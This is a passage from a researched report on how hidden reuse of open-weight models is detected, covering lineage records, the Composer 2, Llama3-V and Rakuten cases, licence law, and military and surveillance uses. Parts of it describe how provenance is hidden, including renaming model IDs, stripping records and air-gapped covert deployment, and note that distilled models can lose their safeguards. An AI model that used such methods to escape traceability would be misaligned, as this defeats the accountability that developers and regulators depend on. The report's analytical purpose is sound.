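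Outsiders can often recover the missing information. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the omitted settings and reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers adopted it and recorded their other inputs, outsiders could verify many quantized copies. Fine-tuned models would be much harder to reproduce, since outsiders would need the training data and have to repeat the whole training run.

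### Component lists and lineage records

Software companies use component lists, which record what went into a product, to find which of their products contain a faulty part. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI that can include base models, datasets and licences. But Jewitt and colleagues note that nothing fills in these lists automatically, so someone has to write down the base model, as on a Hugging Face page. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that the lists describe a product's contents but not how it was made.

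A lineage record describes the process. The in-toto system, which software developers already use, has each party sign a statement about its own step. For a model, the chain might look like this:

1. Meta signs the hash of its original weights.
2. A firm signs a statement that it fine-tuned the weights with that hash, and gives the hash of the result.
3. A repackager signs a statement that it quantized the firm's model, and gives the hash of the copy.

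An examiner who has the quantized copy can compute its hash, find the third statement and follow the hashes back to Meta. The signatures also identify everyone who altered the model, which neither a fingerprint nor a licence label can do. Liu and Tsai describe a similar draft internet standard that records hashes of the source weights, the quantized copy and the quantization tool.

A firm could sign a statement that names the wrong base model, and the signature would prove only that the firm made the claim. Special hardware can provide better evidence by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but the firm would have to train its model on that hardware.

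| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Who approved these exact files, and that they haven't changed | Which model they came from |
| Component list | At most, what its author declared | Whether the declaration is complete and true |
| Signed lineage record | Who claims to have made each change, and to which files | Whether each claim is true, unless someone can repeat the step or hardware vouches for it |

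The weights run without the signature, the list or the lineage statements, so anyone can copy the weights alone into a new folder and publish the model under another name. If they also change one weight, the model's hash no longer matches any earlier statement. Xu and colleagues suggest embedding licence information in the weights themselves, but this would have the same weaknesses as other inserted marks.

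A missing record would be more suspicious if honest publishers nearly always provided one. Hugging Face could refuse uploads without a lineage record, and anyone who had stripped the record would then have to invent a false history or claim to have trained the model from scratch. The platform could check that claim by comparing the model's weights with those of known base models, using a test like the one by Zhu and colleagues. This would make it harder to pass off a copy as an original model on Hugging Face, but the firm in the example could still send its model directly to the agency.

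## How hidden reuse and licence breaches came to light

Several developers have released models without naming the base model, which outsiders then identified. In the best-known cases, the base model's name was still in a settings file or in the product's network traffic, or the new model had a skill it could hardly have learned from anything else, so outsiders didn't need a fingerprinting method. The developers usually acknowledged the reuse or apologised within days of being exposed. Lawsuits have been less common, partly because it is unclear what the base model's developer could win.

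### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026, the American company Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Anysphere called the model "frontier-level" in its launch post and gave its prices and test scores, but did not name the model it was built on.

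A developer who goes by the name Fynn worked it out within hours. VentureBeat describes how Fynn set up a debug proxy, a program that displays the messages an application sends to its server, and routed Cursor's traffic through it. One request contained this identifier:

accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

The identifier contains the names of both the company, Anysphere, and the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning and "0317" for 17 March, two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again, so the identifier was visible only briefly.

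A label like this is weak evidence by itself, since a company can call a model anything. But Cursor confirmed the finding within hours. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose K2.5 after tests that included how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained K2.5 further on data that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which updated all the weights.

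Moonshot had released K2.5 under the MIT licence with one extra clause, which a commenter copied into the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Under the clause, any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

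Cursor was probably well above the revenue threshold. The newsletter Natural 20 gave Cursor's reported revenue as $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Even if only revenue from Composer 2 counted, 12% of that would have been enough to reach the threshold. Robinson's point about computation makes no difference, because the clause sets no limit on how much further training a derivative may have had.

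If the public licence applied, Cursor had probably broken it by not displaying the name, but Moonshot did not accuse it of doing so. In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Companies can agree private terms that replace a public licence. The agreement in this case may have waived the naming requirement, or it may have covered only the hosting and left the requirement in force. Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the requirement. Cursor admits that it should have credited Moonshot, but a licence breach hasn't been established because outsiders haven't seen the agreement.

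Moonshot's next licence puts more of the burden on hosting companies. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that a company that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. This should be easier to police than a naming rule, because few companies have the hardware to host K3 at scale and they advertise the models they offer, whereas a product's maker can choose not to disclose its base model.

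### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A name revealed the base model in the Cursor case, but in an earlier case the strongest clue was what the model could do. On 29 May 2024, a small team announced Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. China Daily identified two of the team, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, as Stanford computer science students and the third, Aljadery, as a University of Southern California graduate. Internet users soon noticed that Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

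Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same structure and configuration file, Yicai Global reported. According to BestHub, a technology site, Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code without changes, and MiniCPM's weights ran on Llama3-V's code once testers had renamed the variables. BestHub also says that when testers added a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights, the result behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

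Matching code and structure show only that the models shared a design, which the students could have taken from public files while training their own weights. That would not easily explain how Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, said that his group had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never published the data. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, he added that Llama3-V made the same errors as his team's model.

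The slips worked much like the secret questions that some developers insert before release, although nobody had planned this. Copied weights are a far simpler explanation than distillation, the main alternative. For distillation, the students would have had to collect many images of the slips, get MiniCPM to read them and train on its answers. Anyone who had downloaded both models could have checked by comparing the weights.

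The authors withdrew the model within days. The South China Morning Post quoted two of them admitting that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June and, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. The authors were accused of plagiarism, and public embarrassment put pressure on them. ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, expressed regret and called for a more open and trusting community.

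### Rakuten AI 3.0 and the missing notice

On 17 March 2026, two days before Composer 2 appeared, the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Rakuten developed the model as part of a programme that Japan's economy ministry promotes, and described it as the country's largest high-performance AI model.

Rakuten said it had drawn on the open-source community's work but did not name a base model, according to the news site Coinlive. Users then found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the Rakuten model's settings file, config.json. The model's size and the length of text it can handle also matched DeepSeek V3.

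The entry in config.json specifies which design software should load, so it would be there even if Rakuten had trained its own weights from scratch using DeepSeek's design. Rakuten's response is better evidence. The technology blog KOCPC reports that the original upload lacked DeepSeek's MIT licence text, and that Rakuten added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after criticism.

If this account is right, it is the clearest licence breach among these cases, because keeping the copyright notice is almost the only condition of the MIT licence. The audit by Jewitt and colleagues showed that this kind of breach was very common. Rakuten attracted attention because it is a large company with government support, and because the omission hid the Chinese origin of a model presented as a Japanese achievement.

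### Meta's takedown notices for LLaMA

Meta tried to stop copies of its first LLaMA models from spreading, and nobody had to work out where the copies came from. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the models to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users then put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests.

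These requests relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that gives platforms a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains. In its 20 March 2023 notice to GitHub, Meta (2023) named one repository, llama-dl, and said that most or all of other users' copies of it infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

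The notice asserts that Meta owns the copyright in LLaMA, but gives no argument for this and identifies the work only by a link to the announcement. It doesn't mention the research licence. That made sense, because a copyright claim, if valid, works against anyone, including people who had got the files from 4chan and never agreed to the licence.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta eventually gave up because the model was spreading and people had begun to contest its takedown notices. Once an uploader files a formal objection, the platform normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. To keep contested copies offline, Meta would have had to ask a judge to rule on whether it owned any copyright in the weights.

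After the leak, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 that Meta seemed to have done minimal vetting of applicants and that the full model had appeared online within days (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let the public download its models and relied on licence terms rather than vetting.

### Simple clues and formal tests

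| Case | What gave it away | Who acted | Term at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copies circulated under the model's own name | Meta | Copyright | GitHub applied a notice to 403 repositories; Meta later gave up |
| Llama3-V, 2024 | Matching files; a skill learned from private data, with the same errors | Outside users, ModelBest and Tsinghua researchers | Credit for the original work | Apology and withdrawal |
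| Rakuten AI 3.0, 2026 | "deepseek_v3" in a settings file | Outside users | The MIT licence's notice requirement | Rakuten added an acknowledgement |
| Composer 2, 2026 | An identifier in network traffic | One user | The naming clause in K2.5's licence | Cursor named the base model; Moonshot said the use was authorised |

In each of these cases, outsiders found a clue that anyone could understand, without relying on a statistical fingerprint. The people responsible then admitted the connection, as Mistral's chief executive also did after the miqu leak, and this quickly settled which model had been used. In the Pangu dispute, the evidence was a statistical comparison, Huawei denied the claim, and the question stayed open.

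Formal tests would matter most when the company behind a product says nothing or denies the claim. Composer 2 would have been difficult to test. Cursor has kept the model's weights private, so only tests based on the model's answers were possible. By Robinson's account, Cursor had also put about three times as much computation into its own training as had gone into the base model.

Outsiders could also have checked the tokenizer, which a derivative model normally keeps from its parent. A service that bills by the token shows how many tokens it counted in a given text. If the counts match Kimi's on hundreds of unusual strings, the service very probably uses Kimi's tokenizer. A match would narrow the search but not prove that the model was derived from Kimi, because a developer can adopt a published tokenizer and train new weights.

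The known cases are little evidence of how common hidden reuse is. They came to light because someone had left a name in place or trained on very unusual data, and Fynn's own advice to Cursor was to "at least rename the model ID". A company that did so would have a good chance of escaping detection. The known cases also involve prominent products that thousands of people could examine. But in the invented example, nobody outside the immigration agency could intercept its assistant's traffic on an internal network.

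### No known lawsuit over an open-weight licence

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce the use restrictions on its model, even where misuse was obvious. They cite image generators whose licences forbid uses such as harassment, but which many people have used to make sexual images of others without consent. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* lists no lawsuit over Composer 2 as of March 2026.

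A web search and a news search in December 2026 also found no lawsuit over an open-weight licence. Neither search covered court dockets or Lumen, an archive of takedown notices, so an unreported case could exist. Licence terminations are even easier to miss, because a developer can end a licence with a private letter.

Some lawsuits have raised related questions. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers allege that GitHub's Copilot reproduces open-source code without the notices its licences require. That case concerns a model's training data, not how people used its weights. San Francisco's city attorney used a state law against unfair business practices to sue the owners of websites that made sexual images of people without their consent, using altered open models. The models' developers took no part in the case.

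The closest precedent is a Chinese case. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures, and a competitor put the model's architecture and weights into its own camera app (MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025)). On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin. It based the decision on unfair-competition law, not copyright (National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025)). The court said that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests" (quoted in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025)).

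The ruling shows that a developer can win a case over copied weights without proving copyright. But Douyin had never offered its model to the public. A developer that publishes weights invites everyone to download them, so a court would have to decide whether a competitor that does so and then breaks a licence term has acted unfairly in the same way.

### What a developer would have to prove

A developer must own a copyright to sue for infringement, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify for one in the United States. US law requires a human author, but engineers choose only the data and the training method, and an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights arguably fall into that category because they determine the calculations that turn a prompt into an answer.

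Courts protect compiled computer programs, which, like weights, are long strings of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* is more open to the authorship argument, because high-level control of the training could be enough, but considers the functional nature of weights a harder obstacle. In August 2026, the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* said that courts and regulators were still working through the intellectual-property questions that open-weight models raise.

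Developers' fallback arguments are weak. They could claim copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can run the same weights with other software. They could claim it in their selection of training data, but American law has no separate right in databases, and an automated collection of web pages involves little creativity. They could also argue that the weights contain memorised copies of texts they own, but that would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies with the same argument about their own texts.

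If copyright does cover model weights, developers have a reasonable chance of enforcing attribution terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence can be conditions enforceable under copyright law. This applies only to conditions tied to the copyright itself, so a developer may have to enforce other promises, perhaps including bans on particular uses such as military ones, through contract law.

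A contract requires agreement, and American courts usually find agreement if a website gave users reasonable notice of its terms. Someone who clicks "accept" on Meta's download page has probably made a contract. But people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and a contract doesn't bind someone who never dealt with the developer or saw its terms. The developer's contract claim is therefore weakest against people who use models several steps removed from the original release, where the use restrictions usually no longer appear.

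Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that ordinary contracts escape this rule because they bind only the people who agree to them, and many courts have followed that ruling. Henderson and Lemley see a recent trend toward overriding contracts, especially where a company uses one to create rights that copyright law denies it. A developer that relies on a contract because its weights have no copyright would be doing this. Henderson and Lemley think some narrow terms on responsible use could survive, but that terms forbidding competition are much less likely to.

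Unclear licence wording adds to the risk for both sides. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget in *A legal minefield* that custom model licences carry a legal risk that real open-source licences don't. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a standard licence framework for models, but it can't resolve the copyright question.

A court can order a defendant to give its weights to an expert, who could show with near certainty that they descend from Llama. But Meta would need a credible case before a court would order this, and a match wouldn't show how the defendant obtained the model. The weights are the same whether the defendant downloaded them from Meta's own page or from a re-upload without any terms, so Meta would also need download records or the defendant's own documents to prove that the defendant had accepted the licence.

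In many disputes, the parties are also in different countries. Moonshot is Chinese and Cursor is American, while DeepSeek is Chinese and Rakuten is Japanese. A developer that won under China's unfair-competition law would still have to get the judgment recognised abroad, or sue again under a foreign law that may treat weights differently.

Large developers can afford lawyers, as Henderson and Lemley point out, so legal fees alone don't explain the absence of lawsuits. Suing could do them more harm than the fees would. Developers publish weights partly to attract users. Moonshot gained more publicity from Composer 2 than it could have bought, and a lawsuit might have sent Cursor and similar companies to another base model. Losing could be worse still, because a ruling that weights have no copyright would weaken every licence the developer had issued. As long as nobody tests the question in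 court, companies with reputations to protect still have a reason to comply with the licences.

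## Military uses and how they became known

Outsiders have found dozens of military projects that name an open-weight model. They found them in material published by the users and their suppliers, mainly journal papers, patent applications, calls for bids and advertisements. No one tested a system's weights or its answers in any of the cases below.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a model that answers questions on military subjects. They included Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported on the paper for Reuters on 1 November. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) analysed it the same day for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington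 think tank.

The researchers named their base model as a version of Llama with 13 billion weights, but it is less clear whether they meant the original LLaMA or Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original. Cheung also links it to Llama 2, but cites Meta's paper on the original and mentions a training corpus of one trillion tokens. Those details fit the original, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and trained it on two trillion tokens.

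If it was the original, the team needed either Meta's approval or a leaked copy. Neither account explains where it got the weights.

The team fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what it could achieve. But she was comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch, and fine-tuning can work with far less data. Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, became a capable chat model after fine-tuning on about 70,000 conversations.

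ChatBIT beat Vicuna in the researchers' own tests, which scored answers by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference answer. For example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, and Vicuna did not. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

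According to Cheung, the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for operational support. But *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, notes that the ChatBIT paper also calls current language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence (the analysis of public information) because they make things up. It therefore seems safest to describe ChatBIT as a research prototype.

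Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Six weeks after her statement, on 13 December, Geng's institute applied for a patent on a method for turning English websites into Chinese news briefs, with Geng as the first-named inventor. Haver found that Llama was one of the models mentioned in the application.

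Other Chinese arms researchers had worked with Llama. Cheung describes a paper from the aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 helped choose how to jam enemy radar in a simulation, raising the system's scores by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops.

### Llama and gpt-oss in American defence work

On 4 November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT reports, Meta made Llama available to US agencies that work on defence and national security. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) also names fourteen companies that support those agencies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that the offer also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta is unlikely to have arranged all this in three days, so the announcement was probably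 not a response to ChatBIT.

Llama's licence rules out military applications (Fortune, 2024). Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the change as an example of a Western company appearing to ignore its ethical principles.

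The suppliers described their products themselves. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the customer's premises. Oracle used Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama for national security work and sold the result as Defense Llama, so the base model is clear from the product's name.

Meta (2025) said that by September 2025 dozens of companies and other organisations were using Llama to supply tools to the American military and intelligence services. Promotional statements like this are good evidence that the products exist and that agencies can get them, but weaker evidence of how much anyone uses them or for which decisions.

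Defense Llama and ChatBIT are both Llama models fine-tuned for military users, and a comparison of weights would trace both to Meta. Yet Meta approved Defense Llama and condemned ChatBIT. An examiner who came across an unlabelled military derivative of Llama would have to find out who was using it before deciding whether it broke Meta's terms.

Military users of gpt-oss don't need an exception, because OpenAI released the models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, together with a separate usage policy. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice about a WIRED article, describes significant interest from the US military and its contractors, who want systems they can customise and run offline. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

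At least one American company has trained gpt-oss-20b for military work. Its software runs on the user's own device and answers questions about documents the user selects. The company has described the system publicly, but it could have built it without disclosing it.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese tenders

The PLA posts many of its calls for bids on a public website. A call for bids is better evidence of serious intent than a research paper, because the unit issuing it is preparing to spend money, but it doesn't show that the unit received a working system.

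In October 2025, Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen of that year's PLA tenders indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months with explicit requests for DeepSeek-based tools. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that this is a small number, because the procurement website carries about 25,000 notices a day. That is around 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000.

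Haver found the first such notice in February 2025, only a month after DeepSeek released R1, and counted over 150 references to DeepSeek by late May. Some documents contained more than one reference, so the number of documents was lower.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes some of the notices. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range (a network on which soldiers practise attack and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. A third notice was for a system to control groups of unmanned vehicles.

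One of their examples names a DeepSeek model but may involve Meta's weights. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The only model of that size that DeepSeek had released was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which derives from Meta's Llama 3.3. If the laboratory meant this model, Meta could argue that its ban on military use applied. A search of the tenders for "Llama" would have missed this request.

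Two committees of the US House of Representatives published further notices on 20 November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises them:

| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network, which staff could adapt locally |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
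| May | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Models for writing software and building agents, on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July | DeepSeek | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

The last notice uses the same two phrases as the one from Anhui, so both may belong to a single project. A buyer can publish a request for comments, a tender and an award for the same purchase, so a count of notices can overstate the number of projects.

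The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported with "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a PLA cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. Such a channel would not show which models the unit runs. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the report draws partly on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

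DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions in 2025. The US State Department said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders can't confirm this, because a PLA unit or its contractor can download the weights without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. R1's MIT licence permits such downloads.

Chinese firms and researchers also make claims about finished systems. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can support combat operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an example of what DeepSeek makes possible. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review existed. A language model is an odd choice for steering a vehicle, and Reuters doesn't explain what DeepSeek does in the P60.

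Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this either, and the repeated 48 makes the figures seem more promotional than measured.

Cheung and Lau found pilot projects in the armed forces and the police, but also some scepticism. Chinese defence institutes complained that response times were unstable and that tests were too small to be reliable. Much of the money also goes on hardware. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts, appears to earn a significant share of its revenue from selling AI hardware to the PLA and other defence customers.

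### Models named in patents and brochures

A patent application can name models that the applicant has never run. In September 2024, an institute of the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on summarising intelligence with language models. According to Haver, the application refers to models including Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, as well as Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind never released those three, so the institute can't have downloaded them. The institute probably listed many alternatives to make the patent broader, as applicants often do.

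Other applications are more specific. One from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, on processing satellite images, repeatedly refers to Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. Its diagrams also contain OpenAI's logo, though Haver could not tell whether the inventors had used OpenAI's tools. A research institute of Norinco based its design for a military intelligence model on ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

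Authors can also be wrong about the models they discuss. Cheung and Lau report that experts at a PLA artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3, even though it sometimes chose targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and both have 671 billion weights. The experts may have been thinking of other versions, so even a document that gives a model's exact name may not show which weights its authors would use.

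Suppliers reveal details when they advertise. DataExa, a Chinese company whose customers include several branches of the PLA, sells the Tianji military large model. In October 2023, it said in a press release that it had developed Tianji on a platform that integrated ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM (an open model from an international research project). A promotional video the next month showed the interface, and Haver concluded from it that the intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM. A year later, DataExa applied for a patent on a method for making a military model from Qwen. The company can therefore change the underlying model while keeping the product's name.

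Another supplier, TRS, comes closest to documenting a delivery. Its annual report for 2024 describes a model for open-source intelligence, derived from a larger model built on DeepSeek. The report lists two PLA universities and "multiple defense departments" as customers. An annual report is probably more reliable than a brochure, since a company can get into trouble for inventing customers in one. Haver still rates the PLA's use of the model as only likely, and warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate how well their tools work.

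### Military papers on closed American models

Chinese military researchers have also used models whose weights they could not download. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

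Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could handle sensitive source code inside military networks. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that sorts social media posts.

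Not all of the 80 documents describe military systems trained on American models. Reuters also describes a drone project at the National University of Defense Technology and a target-recognition project at the Academy of Military Science, but names no American model in either. Both groups used distillation to make a model small enough to run on equipment in the field.

OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic said that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and that it monitors for breaches of its policies. It added that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards.

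Closed access didn't make this use traceable from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the requests in their logs, but the public learned of them from the researchers' own papers. Once the new model runs inside a military network, the provider can monitor it no better than Meta can monitor ChatBIT.

### What is known about each case

| Case | Source of the evidence | How outsiders identified the model | Tested or deployed? | Developer's answer |
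|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Research paper | Authors named it | Tested; deployment unknown | Meta: unauthorised |
| Defense Llama and other American Llama products | Company announcements | Suppliers named it | On offer to agencies; extent of use unknown | Meta: approved |
| Military version of gpt-oss-20b | Company's own description | Company named it | Developed; deployment unknown | No approval needed under Apache 2.0 |
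| DeepSeek and Qwen in PLA tenders | Procurement notices | Buyers named it | Requested; some pilots | No reply from DeepSeek or Alibaba |
| Norinco P60 | Publicity at its launch | Officials named it | Unveiled; service use unknown | No reply from DeepSeek |
| TRS intelligence model | Annual report | Supplier named it | Supplied, by the company's account | None known |
| Unit 96941's code model | Research paper | Authors named GPT-3.5 as the teacher | Trained for military networks; deployment unknown | No reply from OpenAI |

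### Users who publish nothing

Every case in the table is known only because someone wrote down the model's name, and people who write about their work are not typical of everyone who uses these models. Researchers need publications, so they write about their prototypes, while a unit that relies on a finished system has good reason to keep quiet about it. The record therefore consists largely of experiments and requests, and is little help in estimating how many such systems the PLA has deployed.

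Searching for model names also misses buyers who don't specify a model. Besides three likely purchases of generative AI for intelligence work, Haver found fifteen projects that plausibly belonged in the same group, but their notices gave too little information about the models to be sure. A unit that asks for "a large model" and settles the details in private won't appear in any count of DeepSeek tenders. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen in these counts may partly reflect how famous it became in early 2025.

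The record is also heavily tilted towards China. The PLA posts tenders online, anyone can search Chinese patents, and several American organisations pay specialists to read both. For example, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. None of the cases here comes from Russia, Ukraine or Israel, which have all been at war in recent years, but their forces may still use open models.

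CSET recommends continuing to monitor open sources, partly to catch early signs that the PLA is deploying a system. This will work only while the PLA keeps publishing, and each article about its tenders gives it more reason to stop, or at least to leave out the names.

Suppose a navy wants to use Qwen secretly. An engineer downloads the weights at home through a personal account, carries them to work on a drive and fine-tunes them on a network with no internet connection. The navy buys ordinary servers and calls the system by a code name. Hugging Face would have a log entry for a private individual, one of a great many that day. Alibaba could see at most a coded version of that account. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares open models with the Huawei equipment that American networks had to remove. Investigators can find physical equipment, such as a radio on a mast, but the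 committee considers the models' derivatives far harder to locate.

If a captured device, such as a downed drone, held an unencrypted language model in its memory, an examiner could compare the model's weights with those of published models, using a test like the one by Zhu and colleagues, and probably identify the base model. The wreck might also show whose drone it was and what it was doing. But large models are more likely to run at a headquarters than on a drone, and armies seldom capture each other's headquarters. To learn about those systems, outsiders would have to wait for a leak, a defector or an intelligence service willing to publish what it knows.

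## Surveillance, censorship and malware built on open models

People who monitor dissidents or break into computers seldom announce which model they use, unlike arms researchers, who publish papers, and army units, which post tenders. Outsiders mostly learn about them when operators also use a hosted service, whose provider can read their prompts, or leave copies of their software where investigators can examine them.

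News reports about these cases tend to merge findings about which model a tool uses, who operates it, and whether the model made it more effective. Each finding needs its own evidence, and evidence that the model made the tool more effective is the rarest.

### A monitoring tool debugged in ChatGPT

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it called "Peer Review" because their operators promoted and reviewed surveillance tools. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They claimed the assistant read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, looked for calls for protests about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims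 that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

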